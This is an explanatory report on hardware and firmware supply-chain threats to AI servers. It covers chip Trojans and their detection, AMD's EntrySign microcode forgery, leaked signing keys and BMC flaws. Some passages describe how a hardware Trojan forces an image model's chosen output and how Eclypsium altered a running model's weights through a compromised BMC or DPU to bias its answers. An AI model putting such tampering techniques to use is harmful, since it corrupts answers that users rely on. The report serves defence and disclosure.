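The team tested this on four image collections: handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and the much larger ImageNet. On clean hardware, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6% of the pictures with the pattern. With the Trojan in place, the single-neuron version gave that answer every time. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 2.6%, with the largest drop on ImageNet. A customer who had carefully measured the original model's accuracy might notice the drop, but could easily attribute it to the conversion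 for new hardware.

The hardware evidence is weaker. Amgain and colleagues estimated with design software that the circuit could add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power. They call the Trojan undetectable, but they did not make a chip or run hardware detection tests, which they argued would be impractical.

They also put GPUs outside the scope of the attack, which targets custom chips for small devices such as sensors and vehicles. In one of their scenarios, the customer gives a model to the hardware maker, which secretly alters it. A data-centre operator normally loads the weights itself and can check their hash, so the attacker would have to get the operator to adopt an altered model and also put a Trojan in the accelerator. The chip's software would then have to send the right neurons to the right circuits. Amgain and colleagues think a vendor that controls this software could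 make it do so. That is plausible because GPU vendors write their own compilers, but the experiments don't test it.

### What each kind of test can miss

**Functional testing** means feeding inputs to a chip and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Manufacturers already do this to every chip, and it causes no damage. But engineers choose the inputs to exercise the gates they know about, which don't include the Trojan's.

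Trying every input is impractical. If one particular 64-bit value triggers a Trojan, a tester who tries a billion values a second needs about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possibilities. A thousand testers who divide the work could finish in seven months, but if the attacker lengthens the value to 96 bits, which requires only a few more gates, they need 2.5 billion years. Real triggers can also depend on the order of events or on what the chip has stored. King and colleagues calculated that even a modest processor has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible internal states.

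In **side-channel comparison**, engineers measure physical effects of a chip's activity, such as its power consumption, timing, heat or electromagnetic emissions, and compare them with those of a chip they trust, often called a golden chip. A Trojan waiting for its trigger still uses some power, so this method can sometimes detect one that never activates during the test.

One limit of these comparisons is that they miss very small Trojans, because the normal differences between two Trojan-free chips mask their signal. According to Becker and colleagues, the smallest Trojans they typically detect are between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the whole design. King's shadow mode, at about one gate in 1,300, falls within that range. HAMLOCK's smallest circuit is at its edge, and A2 in a large chip would be far below it.

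The other problem is confirming that the golden chip, the reference used for comparison, is free of Trojans. A laboratory can measure a few chips and then take them apart to check them, which works if the layout they are checked against contains no Trojan and the inspection is thorough. If the designer planted the Trojan, every chip contains it, so the comparison won't reveal it.

**Formal checking** uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property, for example that no ordinary program can switch on administrator privileges. A proof covers every possible input, including those that would take a tester 585 years to try, but only for the properties someone thought to state. It also applies only to the design files, so it cannot detect changes made later at the foundry, such as A2 and the dopant Trojans.

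**Imaging** compares the finished chip with its layout. It does not require guessing the trigger, but it destroys the chip. King and colleagues cited figures from 2000 that reconstructing a single chip's circuits could cost up to $250,000 and take up to a week. Comparing images with a known layout is simpler, and a German and Belgian team has measured how well it works.

### Forty changes in four chips

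Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research. Each came from a different manufacturing generation, from 90 nanometres down to 28, with progressively smaller features. Nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips, so one group of the researchers made ten small changes to each design file instead. The other group had to find where each chip differed from its file, without knowing what had changed.

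Researchers ground and etched the silicon away from the back, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare each standard cell with the design file.

| Generation | Cells compared | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
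| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were on the 28 nm chip, where the team had swapped one type of cell for another. Added cells stand out because they occupy places where the layout has only filler, while a swapped cell can look much like the original.

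It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Only about one alarm in fifteen was real, and on the 28 nm chip only one in 52. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers expect that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would help. They also published their images, design data and software so that others could improve on the result.

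This is the best public evidence that imaging can find small changes made at a foundry, but it falls well short of showing that the method would work on an AI accelerator. The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an H100, and the images would have to be sharper because the H100's features are much smaller. A well-funded laboratory could shorten the time by running many microscopes at once. False alarms might be the harder problem, because at the 28 nm rate a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000.

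The experiment also relied on the assumptions that the layout was free of Trojans and that a Trojan would add or replace cells. If the designer had put a Trojan in the layout, it would match the images exactly.

### How many chips to destroy

Since imaging destroys the chip, an inspector can examine only a sample and must assume that the rest are the same. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered chip is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

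Suppose 1% of the chips in a very large delivery are altered. An inspector who destroys 100 chips has a 37% chance of finding no altered chips. With 300 chips, the chance falls to about 5%. Inspecting them at the old upper price of $250,000 each would cost $75 million, plus the price of the chips. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, the inspector needs about 3,000 chips to reach the same 5%.

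This assumes that inspection always detects a Trojan in a chip it examines. If it detects an altered chip only half the time, inspecting 300 chips leaves a 22% chance of finding none.

How well sampling works therefore depends on where in the supply chain the attacker acts. If a foundry alters the masks, the stencils it uses to print chips, every chip printed with them contains the Trojan, and thoroughly inspecting one might be enough to find it. A courier who swaps a few chips in transit, much as the NSA put implants in servers and routers during shipping, leaves almost all of the chips clean. If one chip in a delivery of 10,000 is altered, the inspector has to inspect, and so destroy, 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

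The sample also has to come from the customer's own delivery if the attacker might have sent that customer a special batch.

### The dispute over the ProASIC3

The best-known claim about a commercial chip dates from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of the British security company Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military and industrial customers. Actel had designed it, and another American company, Microsemi, had since bought Actel. Their paper, *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported undocumented commands on the chip's test port, which engineers use to check and program it.

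A secret key protected these commands, and the researchers recovered it with sensitive side-channel measurements. They reported that someone with the key could switch off the chip's protections, read a customer's confidential design from it and change its security keys. The access was built into the silicon, so no update could remove it from chips already in use.

Skorobogatov and Woods called this a deliberate backdoor. Microsemi replied that it had been unable to confirm or deny their findings, and that it had not designed any feature to bypass its customers' security. It acknowledged an internal test facility for factory checks and failure analysis, which it said was disabled in shipped devices unless the customer supplied a passcode. The security consultant Robert Graham argued that chips often contain such test functions and that this one was probably left over from development. The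 access appeared to be part of Actel's own design, and the researchers had no evidence to support some early press reports that blamed China.

Both sides could be largely right. By Thomas and Francillon's comparison, the access was a backdoor if Actel's engineers knew that it worked in shipped chips and customers did not know, even if it was meant only for testing. It was a vulnerability if the engineers believed they had disabled it.

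Other researchers have not agreed on how to classify the ProASIC3 finding either. Amgain and colleagues treat backdoors in "military-grade FPGAs" as documented fact. In conference slides from 2013, the year after the ProASIC3 paper, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware Trojan and that all examples came from academia. They probably meant circuits added maliciously, which may not describe the ProASIC3's test commands.

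The case is still encouraging for inspectors in one way, since two outsiders found an undocumented function without the design files or a golden chip. They could find it because it responded to commands on a port that they could reach and measure. A Trojan that stays dormant until it receives a 96-bit value would have given them much less to measure.

### What AI-assisted checking adds

Checking a chip design for security problems takes a lot of expert labour. Experts have to decide what needs protecting, work out possible attacks, write tests and state the properties to prove. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that use language models for each of these steps. LAsset, for example, identifies the parts of a design that need protection. ThreatLens and SV-LLM work out possible attacks and plan tests for them, and other tools write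 properties for formal checking or suggest repairs.

The help with formal checking could matter most for Trojans, because a proof covers only the properties that have been listed. A model that can read a whole design and propose thousands of properties might include one that an engineer would not have thought of. Models also produce false information, so Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers confirm a model's suggestions by simulation or formal proof.

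One demonstration of the process used the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, an open-source design from Nvidia. An automated system of AI agents examined one module, which receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system found that the module did not check whether the sender had permission, then wrote tests for this and ran them in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to working parts of the accelerator without any check. The other went to an address that no part uses.

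This may not be a flaw in a real product, because the surrounding chip can block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the module itself. They were looking for missing access controls and did not plant a Trojan for the system to find. The study is evidence that AI can carry out a routine security review of accelerator source code, but only indirect evidence about whether it can find something a clever designer has hidden.

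The system needed the design's source code, as the other tools for these steps generally do. An accelerator's buyer gets a packaged chip, a driver and a manual. Nvidia has not published the design source of its data-centre GPUs, so its customers cannot use these tools on an H20, though Nvidia can.

Even a customer who received the source would have to confirm that the foundry had made the chip from it. The customer would need to trace the source to the layout and then compare the layout with images of the chip, as Puschner and colleagues did. Better image recognition could help with that comparison too, and they think machine learning would probably catch the three changes they missed. But their software also worked from the design files, and a customer without those files would have nothing to compare the images with.

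## AMD's microcode signing flaw and the power to sign updates

A hidden circuit has to be in a chip before it leaves the factory, but a device will accept code throughout its service life from anyone who can sign its firmware.

### How a signed update works

A typical update goes through six steps:

1. The vendor compiles its source code into the file that the device will run.
2. It computes the file's hash and signs the hash with its private signing key. Careful vendors keep this key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key.
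3. The file and the signature travel to the owner, often through a server maker or an operating system company.
4. The device computes the hash again and uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches it. Manufacturers put that public key, or a hash of it, in permanent memory or fuses so that nobody can replace it.
5. If the device has rollback protection, it rejects any version older than the minimum it accepts.
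6. The device installs the file and runs it, usually after a restart.

The signature covers the file's hash, not the file itself. If an attacker can make a second file with the same hash, the vendor's signature is also valid for that file, so the attacker doesn't need the private key.

As with secure boot, a valid signature proves only who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Often only the vendor knows what the code does. Red Hat distributes AMD's processor updates with its version of Linux, but acknowledges in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility" into such files and usually just passes them on.

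### How Google's researchers forged AMD's approval

In February 2025 five Google researchers disclosed a flaw, which they named EntrySign, that let them make AMD processors accept microcode AMD had never signed. Microcode is the lowest layer of code in a processor. Programs consist of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, and microcode determines how the processor carries many of them out. AMD patches it to fix faults in chips it has already sold. According to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *EntrySign*, microcode has more control over the processor than the operating system does, and normally only the manufacturer can change it.

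AMD computed the hash with CMAC, which was the wrong kind of function for the job. CMAC is meant for two parties who share a secret key and want to check that nobody has altered their messages. It works against people who don't have the key, but someone who has it can follow the calculation and adjust a different file until it produces the same result. A proper hash function has no key, and knowing every step of the calculation doesn't help an attacker find a match.

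Every processor needs the CMAC key to check a patch, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others that share it. According to Google's explanation, which the security developer Solar Designer (2025) quotes in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD had taken an example key from a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and reused it across at least four generations of chips. The processors used CMAC both to recognise AMD's public key and to check the contents of a patch, and the researchers defeated both checks even though AMD's private key never left the company.

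The flaw affected Zen 1 to Zen 4, the processor designs that AMD had sold since 2017, and AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025. The affected chips include five generations of EPYC server processors. Many AI servers, including Nvidia's DGX A100, use an EPYC as their main processor. Consumer chips were vulnerable too, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports.

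An attacker needed administrator control of the physical machine to use the flaw. Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, and could not use the flaw from inside it. The cloud company could, and so could an intruder who had taken over its systems. The forged microcode also disappeared when the machine lost power. The researchers wrote that these two limits reduced the flaw's impact, according to a passage from their write-up that a reader quoted in a comment on Tom's Hardware's *You can now jailbreak your AMD CPU*.

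The researchers' demonstration patch changed a single instruction, which normally returns a random number, so that it always returned 4. Solar Designer notes that the patch also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would discard it. A real attacker would leave out that mark, and programs could then generate predictable encryption keys. The attack by Becker and colleagues also weakened a random number generator, but it needed a dishonest foundry, whereas EntrySign required only administrator access.

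AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). That is only mildly reassuring, because malicious microcode is very hard to detect, as Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly point out in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025).

### The repair, and what it did for the processor's reports

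Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. In January 2025 the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page, then deleted the reference within a day or so. Google announced the flaw on 3 February and published its tools a month later.

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the separate security processor inside its chips, so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a patch. Linux developers changed the kernel to load AMD patches for the affected chips only if the patches' hashes are on a built-in list. This blocks forged patches on a system whose kernel is not compromised, but an intruder who already controls the kernel can get around it.

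The flaw also undermined AMD's confidential computing system, SEV-SNP. Before handling secret data, a customer's virtual machine can request a signed report (attestation) from the processor. Until the repair, the customer could not use this report to rule out that the cloud company had loaded forged microcode. Now the customer can require a report showing a repaired version.

A dishonest operator could try to run old firmware and report a new version number. To prevent this, AMD's processors sign each report with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret stored in fuses. Firmware can calculate the keys for older versions but not for newer ones.

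In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that fuse secret from Milan, the EPYC generation that introduced SEV-SNP. They needed only software and control of the host machine, and could then forge reports for any firmware version, even an unreleased one. Their attack builds on a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD issued repaired firmware, but Milan still accepts the old version because its signature remains valid.

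AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act because the attack depended on this earlier flaw. The reply is unconvincing because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the operator, which can install the old firmware on its own machines. On Milan, customers therefore cannot rely on a report that the EntrySign repair is in place if the operator is dishonest. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

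### When the signing key itself gets out

An attacker who has the real private key can sign firmware without exploiting a flaw in the signature check. In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message stole data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and demanded $4 million. According to the group, MSI refused to pay, and the group then published the files. The files included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first code a computer runs. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) reports that the security firm Binarly also found one of the leaked keys on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies.

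MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. This protects them from fake downloads but not from an intruder who is already on the machine. Replacing the keys is hard because manufacturers fuse a hash of the Boot Guard key into the hardware, where nobody can change it. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani were still finding newly released firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys.

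The second case, PKfail, started with carelessness over the Platform Key, the master key that secure boot depends on in PCs and servers. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up firmware to many computer makers, gave them test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" for development. Many makers forgot to replace these keys before selling the devices. The private half of one test key was publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub from January to June 2023.

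Binarly noticed the problem in 2024 and found test keys in about 10% of the 80,000 firmware images it searched. Affected manufacturers included Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Anyone with the leaked key could sign malicious start-up code that might survive even reinstallation of the operating system, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). There was no automatic check for the warning in the key's name.

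Owners can replace a Platform Key, so PKfail was much easier to fix than the MSI leak. Binarly found almost no new firmware with the problem in 2025. But Intel said it no longer supported its affected products, so their owners probably have to replace the key themselves.

Vendors that use fewer keys can guard them more easily, but each theft exposes more devices. Binarly counted seven different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware and 178 in Lenovo's.

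According to Microsoft, a China-based spy group used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies, from May 2023. The stolen key signed login tokens rather than firmware, but both kinds of key let whoever holds them impersonate the owner.

Cleaning up can also mean scrapping hardware. In October 2026 Keystone, which makes small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, decided to destroy 18,835 of them after hackers stole the key that proves a device is genuine (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026). Few data-centre operators could afford to destroy their accelerators.

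### When the lawful signer is the threat

Even if AMD never makes another mistake with its keys, its customers still have to trust that its chips contain no backdoors, that its firmware has no exploitable flaws and that AMD protects its keys. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe this in *AMD SEV-SNP* as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

The one party able to sign updates might be infiltrated. In 2020 it emerged that intruders, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had inserted a backdoor into an update for network-management software while the American company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. Because the signature was valid, their computers accepted the update and installed the backdoor with it.

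A government can also order a company to sign software. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after getting into the phone another way.

Apple could fight the order in public, but a chip company might receive a secret order or be based in a country with no independent court to appeal to. The special version could also be meant for a single customer, and everyone else would then receive ordinary firmware with nothing suspicious to find.

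### Refusing updates or accepting them

An owner who distrusts the signer can stop installing updates, but with EntrySign, refusing one update means missing every later microcode fix. The complete repair requires new start-up firmware (BIOS) from the computer's manufacturer, and processors without it cannot verify patches in AMD's new format. On these machines, updated versions of Linux fall back to the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). Owners whose manufacturer never provides the new BIOS miss the later fixes too.

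AMD's patch fixes the flaw and again makes AMD the only party that can approve microcode. Some researchers therefore prefer to keep unpatched machines. *The Angry Path to Zen*, by Kollenda, describes using them to load custom microcode and study how AMD's own code works, which the signature check normally prevents. But an intruder with administrator access could do the same, so keeping machines unpatched makes sense in a laboratory but not in a data centre.

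Most owners should probably accept updates. Many criminals can exploit a published flaw, while a hostile update requires someone to compromise or coerce the vendor, and could ruin the company if discovered. The balance of risks is different for a power grid or a military data centre whose vendor is in a hostile country, because in a war that country's government might care very little about the company's future sales.

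Such an owner could install fixes in peacetime and freeze all updates when a crisis begins. A freeze would block a shutdown order sent during the crisis, but not code that an earlier update planted. It also requires the owner to control installation, and owners of grid equipment with remote update links don't always have that control.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Staged rollout** means installing an update on a few machines and watching them before updating the rest. An operator with 10,000 servers might start with 100. If the update immediately shuts those down, the other 9,900 keep running. But an attacker can set malicious code to activate after the rollout ends, so the method works better against accidents than against a patient attacker. Delaying the update also leaves most of the servers exposed to the flaw it is meant to fix.

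With **owner-held keys**, a device accepts only firmware that both the vendor and the owner have signed, so the owner can veto an update even if the vendor was forced to sign it. The owner still can't tell what a compiled file does without the source code, so in practice the veto mostly lets the owner choose when to install updates. An owner who loses the key may never be able to update the device again, and if someone steals the key, the added protection is lost.

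The industry's experience with such keys is discouraging. The Platform Key was meant to represent the machine's owner, but manufacturers normally install it, and in the PKfail case they installed a test key. Shen and Qin also found an undocumented feature in Milan that lets another public key replace AMD's. In principle, owners could use something like this to end their dependence on AMD. But one version of Shen and Qin's attack exploited the feature, and they recommend removing it from processors with SEV-SNP.

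**Requiring several signatures** makes a single stolen key useless. Suppose a device requires signatures from two of three keys, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That assumption fails if one company keeps all three keys in the same building, or if one government can give orders to all three signers. The signers therefore need to be in different organisations, and preferably in different countries. Each signer also needs enough access to the source code to know what it is approving. Urgent fixes will take longer because they need more than one signature.

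**Public logs** are meant to expose secret firmware versions. The vendor records the hash of every signed release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being detected, and devices reject any release that isn't in it. A vendor that signed special firmware for one customer would have to log that release too. Researchers could then ask why nobody else had received it, although they couldn't work out what it did from the hash alone.

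Web browsers already use logs like this for the certificates that prove a website's identity. When attackers compromised eight keys belonging to the certificate company eMudhra in October 2026, Chrome's team searched the logs and found no forged certificates, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). The keys could still do harm because some software doesn't check the logs. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warned that billions of older devices and software installations might remain vulnerable after the fixes. Signing and logging services can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one in Sigstore, a public software-signing service, that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

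Shen and Qin's attack was possible because one early piece of Milan's firmware lacked **rollback protection**. Criminals and spies also use old signed code. In an attack on diplomatic networks in Central Asia, intruders with administrator access got past secure boot on patched Windows computers with old, signed start-up programs that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026).

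Revocation lists can block individual programs, but somebody has to keep them complete. Matrosov and Pagani found that for about six months from July 2024, the industry's shared list lacked entries that Microsoft had already added to its own. A minimum version number is simpler, but it prevents owners from going back when a new release breaks something. A vendor could also raise the minimum as part of a hostile update, which would trap owners on it. Owners could avoid this if the device let them raise the minimum themselves after a staged rollout, but an attacker could still install the old version until they did.

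## Management controllers as a remote path into AI servers

An attacker needed administrator control of a machine before they could load forged microcode into its AMD processor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) in most AI servers is designed for remote management, so it can give an attacker that control from a distance.

### A second computer on the circuit board

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage chip and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. It draws standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the main processor runs any code. Only cutting the mains power stops it, according to *Lights Out*, a Black Hat security conference talk by Moore (2026), who heads runZero, a company that scans networks for vulnerable devices.

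An administrator who logs in to the BMC can see the server's screen and use its keyboard and power button remotely. They can also change start-up settings and start the server from a disk image on their own laptop. Engineers say that the BMC runs "below" the operating system because whoever controls the BMC can choose which operating system the server loads, or alter that system before it starts.

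Some BMCs can also access the server's memory directly. Moore describes work from 2019 in which researchers read and changed a server's memory from HPE's and Dell's controllers. They needed no login or software on the server, and its operating system could not detect the access. One team used it to recover the encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. On the HPE controller, the access was limited to a 16-megabyte window, a tiny fraction of the memory that a large AI model occupies. But an attacker who can change the right few bytes of an operating system controls everything it runs.

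Antivirus programs and similar tools run on the server's operating system, so they cannot inspect the BMC's memory or storage. In June 2023 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance that lists anti-malware software, intrusion detection and virtualisation among the protections that do not work against a compromised BMC, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. The list also includes attestation by a trusted platform module, a chip that records what a computer loaded at start-up and that an intruder in the BMC could disable.

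Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the intruder either, because it only rewrites the server's disks. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware, created an extra user account and gave the server back. When the researchers rented the same machine again, IBM had removed the account but not the firmware change. IBM then began reinstalling BMC firmware between customers.

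### What researchers and attackers have done with BMC flaws

Nvidia's offensive security team, whose job is to attack the company's own products, published the most detailed analysis. The team studied a BMC firmware package common in data centres, made by American Megatrends (AMI), the company whose test keys led to PKfail. It worked from a device image without the source code. Nvidia reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits for them. According to Moore, this work was first presented in 2023.

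One of the flaws was in the code that handles login attempts, and an attacker who could reach the BMC over the network could exploit it without an account. Exploiting other flaws required a BMC login, but the researchers also found weaknesses that exposed usernames and let an attacker guess passwords offline. The firmware lacked several memory-error protections that ordinary computers have had for years, which made the exploits easier to write.

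The team used the BMC to take control of the server's operating system without any of its passwords. Secure boot was already off on that machine, but the team confirmed that they could have turned it off themselves, because the BMC could write to the chip that stores the server's start-up settings.

AMI fixed the flaws, and Nvidia issued its own security notices at the same time so that its customers could act sooner. Customers of many other companies needed the same patches. Version 2's *How to find MegaRAC BMCs* (2023) lists AMD, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among the makers whose products contain AMI's MegaRAC firmware.

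The second case, CVE-2024-54085, is also a flaw in MegaRAC, and attackers have exploited it. Anyone with a network connection to the BMC could log in as administrator without a password, then install malicious firmware or make the server restart endlessly. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, confirmed it on several products, including HPE's Cray XD670, a server built around eight Nvidia H100 accelerators. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

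AMI released a fix in March 2025, but owners could install it only after their server's manufacturer had added it to its own firmware. On 25 June CISA added the flaw, which is among the most serious kind of BMC flaw, to its public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The agency did not say who the attackers were or what they did, and there is no public evidence that they used the flaw on AI servers.

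Two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, have less public evidence behind them. Binarly (2026) announced that the flaws let attackers install malicious firmware and leave implants that are hard to remove. Installing firmware normally requires administrator rights on the BMC, so the flaws are most useful to an attacker who has already broken in and wants to keep access. Fixing them requires new BMC firmware with a working check on the images it installs. Binarly also warned that an implant could survive when a cloud company prepares a server for its next customer, and then expose that customer's data and models. Binarly sells firmware security products and was promoting a conference talk, but the 2019 test on IBM's cloud makes the warning credible.

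More flaws will be disclosed. Moore and colleagues collected 282 versions of management firmware from 40 vendors and analysed them with language models, which processed 38 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a month. The researchers confirmed 123 findings and demonstrated some of them on physical servers. runZero lists Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and Fujitsu among the makers affected and is withholding most details until those companies have had time to respond. Attackers can use the same models on the same firmware, much of which is free to download.

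### How many controllers an outsider can reach

An attacker can use these flaws from abroad only if the BMC is reachable. NSA and CISA tell owners never to expose a BMC to the open internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that Moore's scan found 86,000 exposed this way, and 54% of them had at least one of the flaws. A second survey found at least one critical flaw in 29% of more than 120,000 devices inside company networks. Many of the new flaws require a login first, so the share that a stranger could take over in one step is lower.

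Some of the exposure comes from the design of IPMI, a protocol that BMCs have used for remote management since the late 1990s. Under its second version, a BMC must send a value computed from a user's password to anyone who supplies that user's username, even before they log in. An attacker can then test password guesses against this value on their own computer for as long as they like. The security researcher Dan Farmer described this flaw publicly in 2013. In 2026 Moore still found it on 24,129 (59%) of the 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI requests. Another 7,614 accepted a login with no username.

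*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026), a Network World article, quotes a description of IPMI as a "sanctioned backdoor" in its headline. The phrase conveys how much access the protocol gives, but the specification is public and the weakness has been known for thirteen years, so IPMI is a documented remote function with a vulnerability.

These counts don't separate AI servers from other servers. Large AI companies have security teams and probably expose fewer BMCs than small businesses do. The 29% found inside company networks is more relevant to them, because an intruder who gets past the firewall could reach those devices.

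### How Eclypsium changed a running model's answers

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, the study behind the altered answers about Taiwan and chest pain. Eclypsium's researchers worked with Nvidia on an Nvidia computing platform.

According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish news report (Kalaycı, 2026), the researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card such as Nvidia's BlueField. The attack also requires certain security settings to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

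The researchers used this access to alter the weights of a running model without having to retrain it or replace the file it came from. Geller reports that Eclypsium describes a hierarchy of parts with some control over a running model, from software and firmware to memory controllers, management processors and input and output devices. An attacker in any of them might be able to bias the model's answers. Eclypsium also warns that a small change could steer a code-writing model towards an unsafe software component or a weaker check of a website's identity. A programmer might accept such code without noticing the problem, and repairing the model would not remove the code from the product.

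Ordinary monitoring misses the change because operators typically check a model's hash only before loading it. The weights then sit in memory for days or weeks, and if someone alters them there, the file on disk still has the right hash. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap", as International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports. The same gap exists for system prompts, the instructions that the operator gives the model at start-up.

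An operator could recompute the hash while the model runs, but an attacker who can rewrite memory could also tamper with the checking program. The operator could instead send the same questions to several servers and compare the answers. This would reveal a broad change to one server, but it could easily miss a change that affects a single topic, and it would not work if the attacker had changed every server in the same way.

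Nvidia's reply that memory protections block this route is consistent with the study, which assumed they were off. The dispute is about how often they are off in practice, and neither company has published a survey. There is reason to think that having them off isn't rare, because one such protection slows down accelerators that exchange data directly. It makes traffic between devices pass through the main processor, which can check it. Nvidia's own troubleshooting guide for its multi-accelerator software includes instructions for switching off part of this protection on servers that don't run virtual machines.

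It is also feasible for an attacker to take control of the DPU. In the conference talk *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated a way around secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 and then attacked the host server's memory from the card. This makes the study's starting point more plausible.

Both companies have security products to sell. On its *AI infrastructure* page, Eclypsium markets a platform that checks Nvidia accelerators, BMCs and network equipment for this kind of tampering, and Nvidia announced a new security platform for AI agents around the time the study appeared. Eclypsium had also joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups in December 2025. The demonstration is still probably sound. Nvidia had little to gain from helping to show that its own platform could give dangerous medical advice, and two outside experts reviewed the results at the request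 of CNN, which broke the story, and found them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA.

### The spy chips that nobody has produced

The most famous story about a hidden way into servers also involves the BMC. In *The Big Hack*, published on 4 October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* claimed that Chinese military agents had got factories in China to add chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, to circuit boards made for Supermicro. The chips were supposedly connected to the BMC, which let them contact outside computers and prepare the server to accept new code. The magazine said that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people, nearly all of them anonymous, had confirmed parts of the account.

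Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract the article. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert named as a source in the article, said afterwards that the details looked uncomfortably like hypothetical examples he had given the reporter. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co., which tested a sample of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the article and published a longer version of the accusation in February 2021, and Supermicro denied that too.

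In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack is possible by demonstrating a small implant that altered the data passing between a Supermicro board's BMC and its storage chip. Moore's talk also identifies an internal connection that the BMC uses to communicate with power supplies, network cards and accelerators. Nothing on this connection checks whether a component is genuine, so a counterfeit part could attack the BMC from inside the server.

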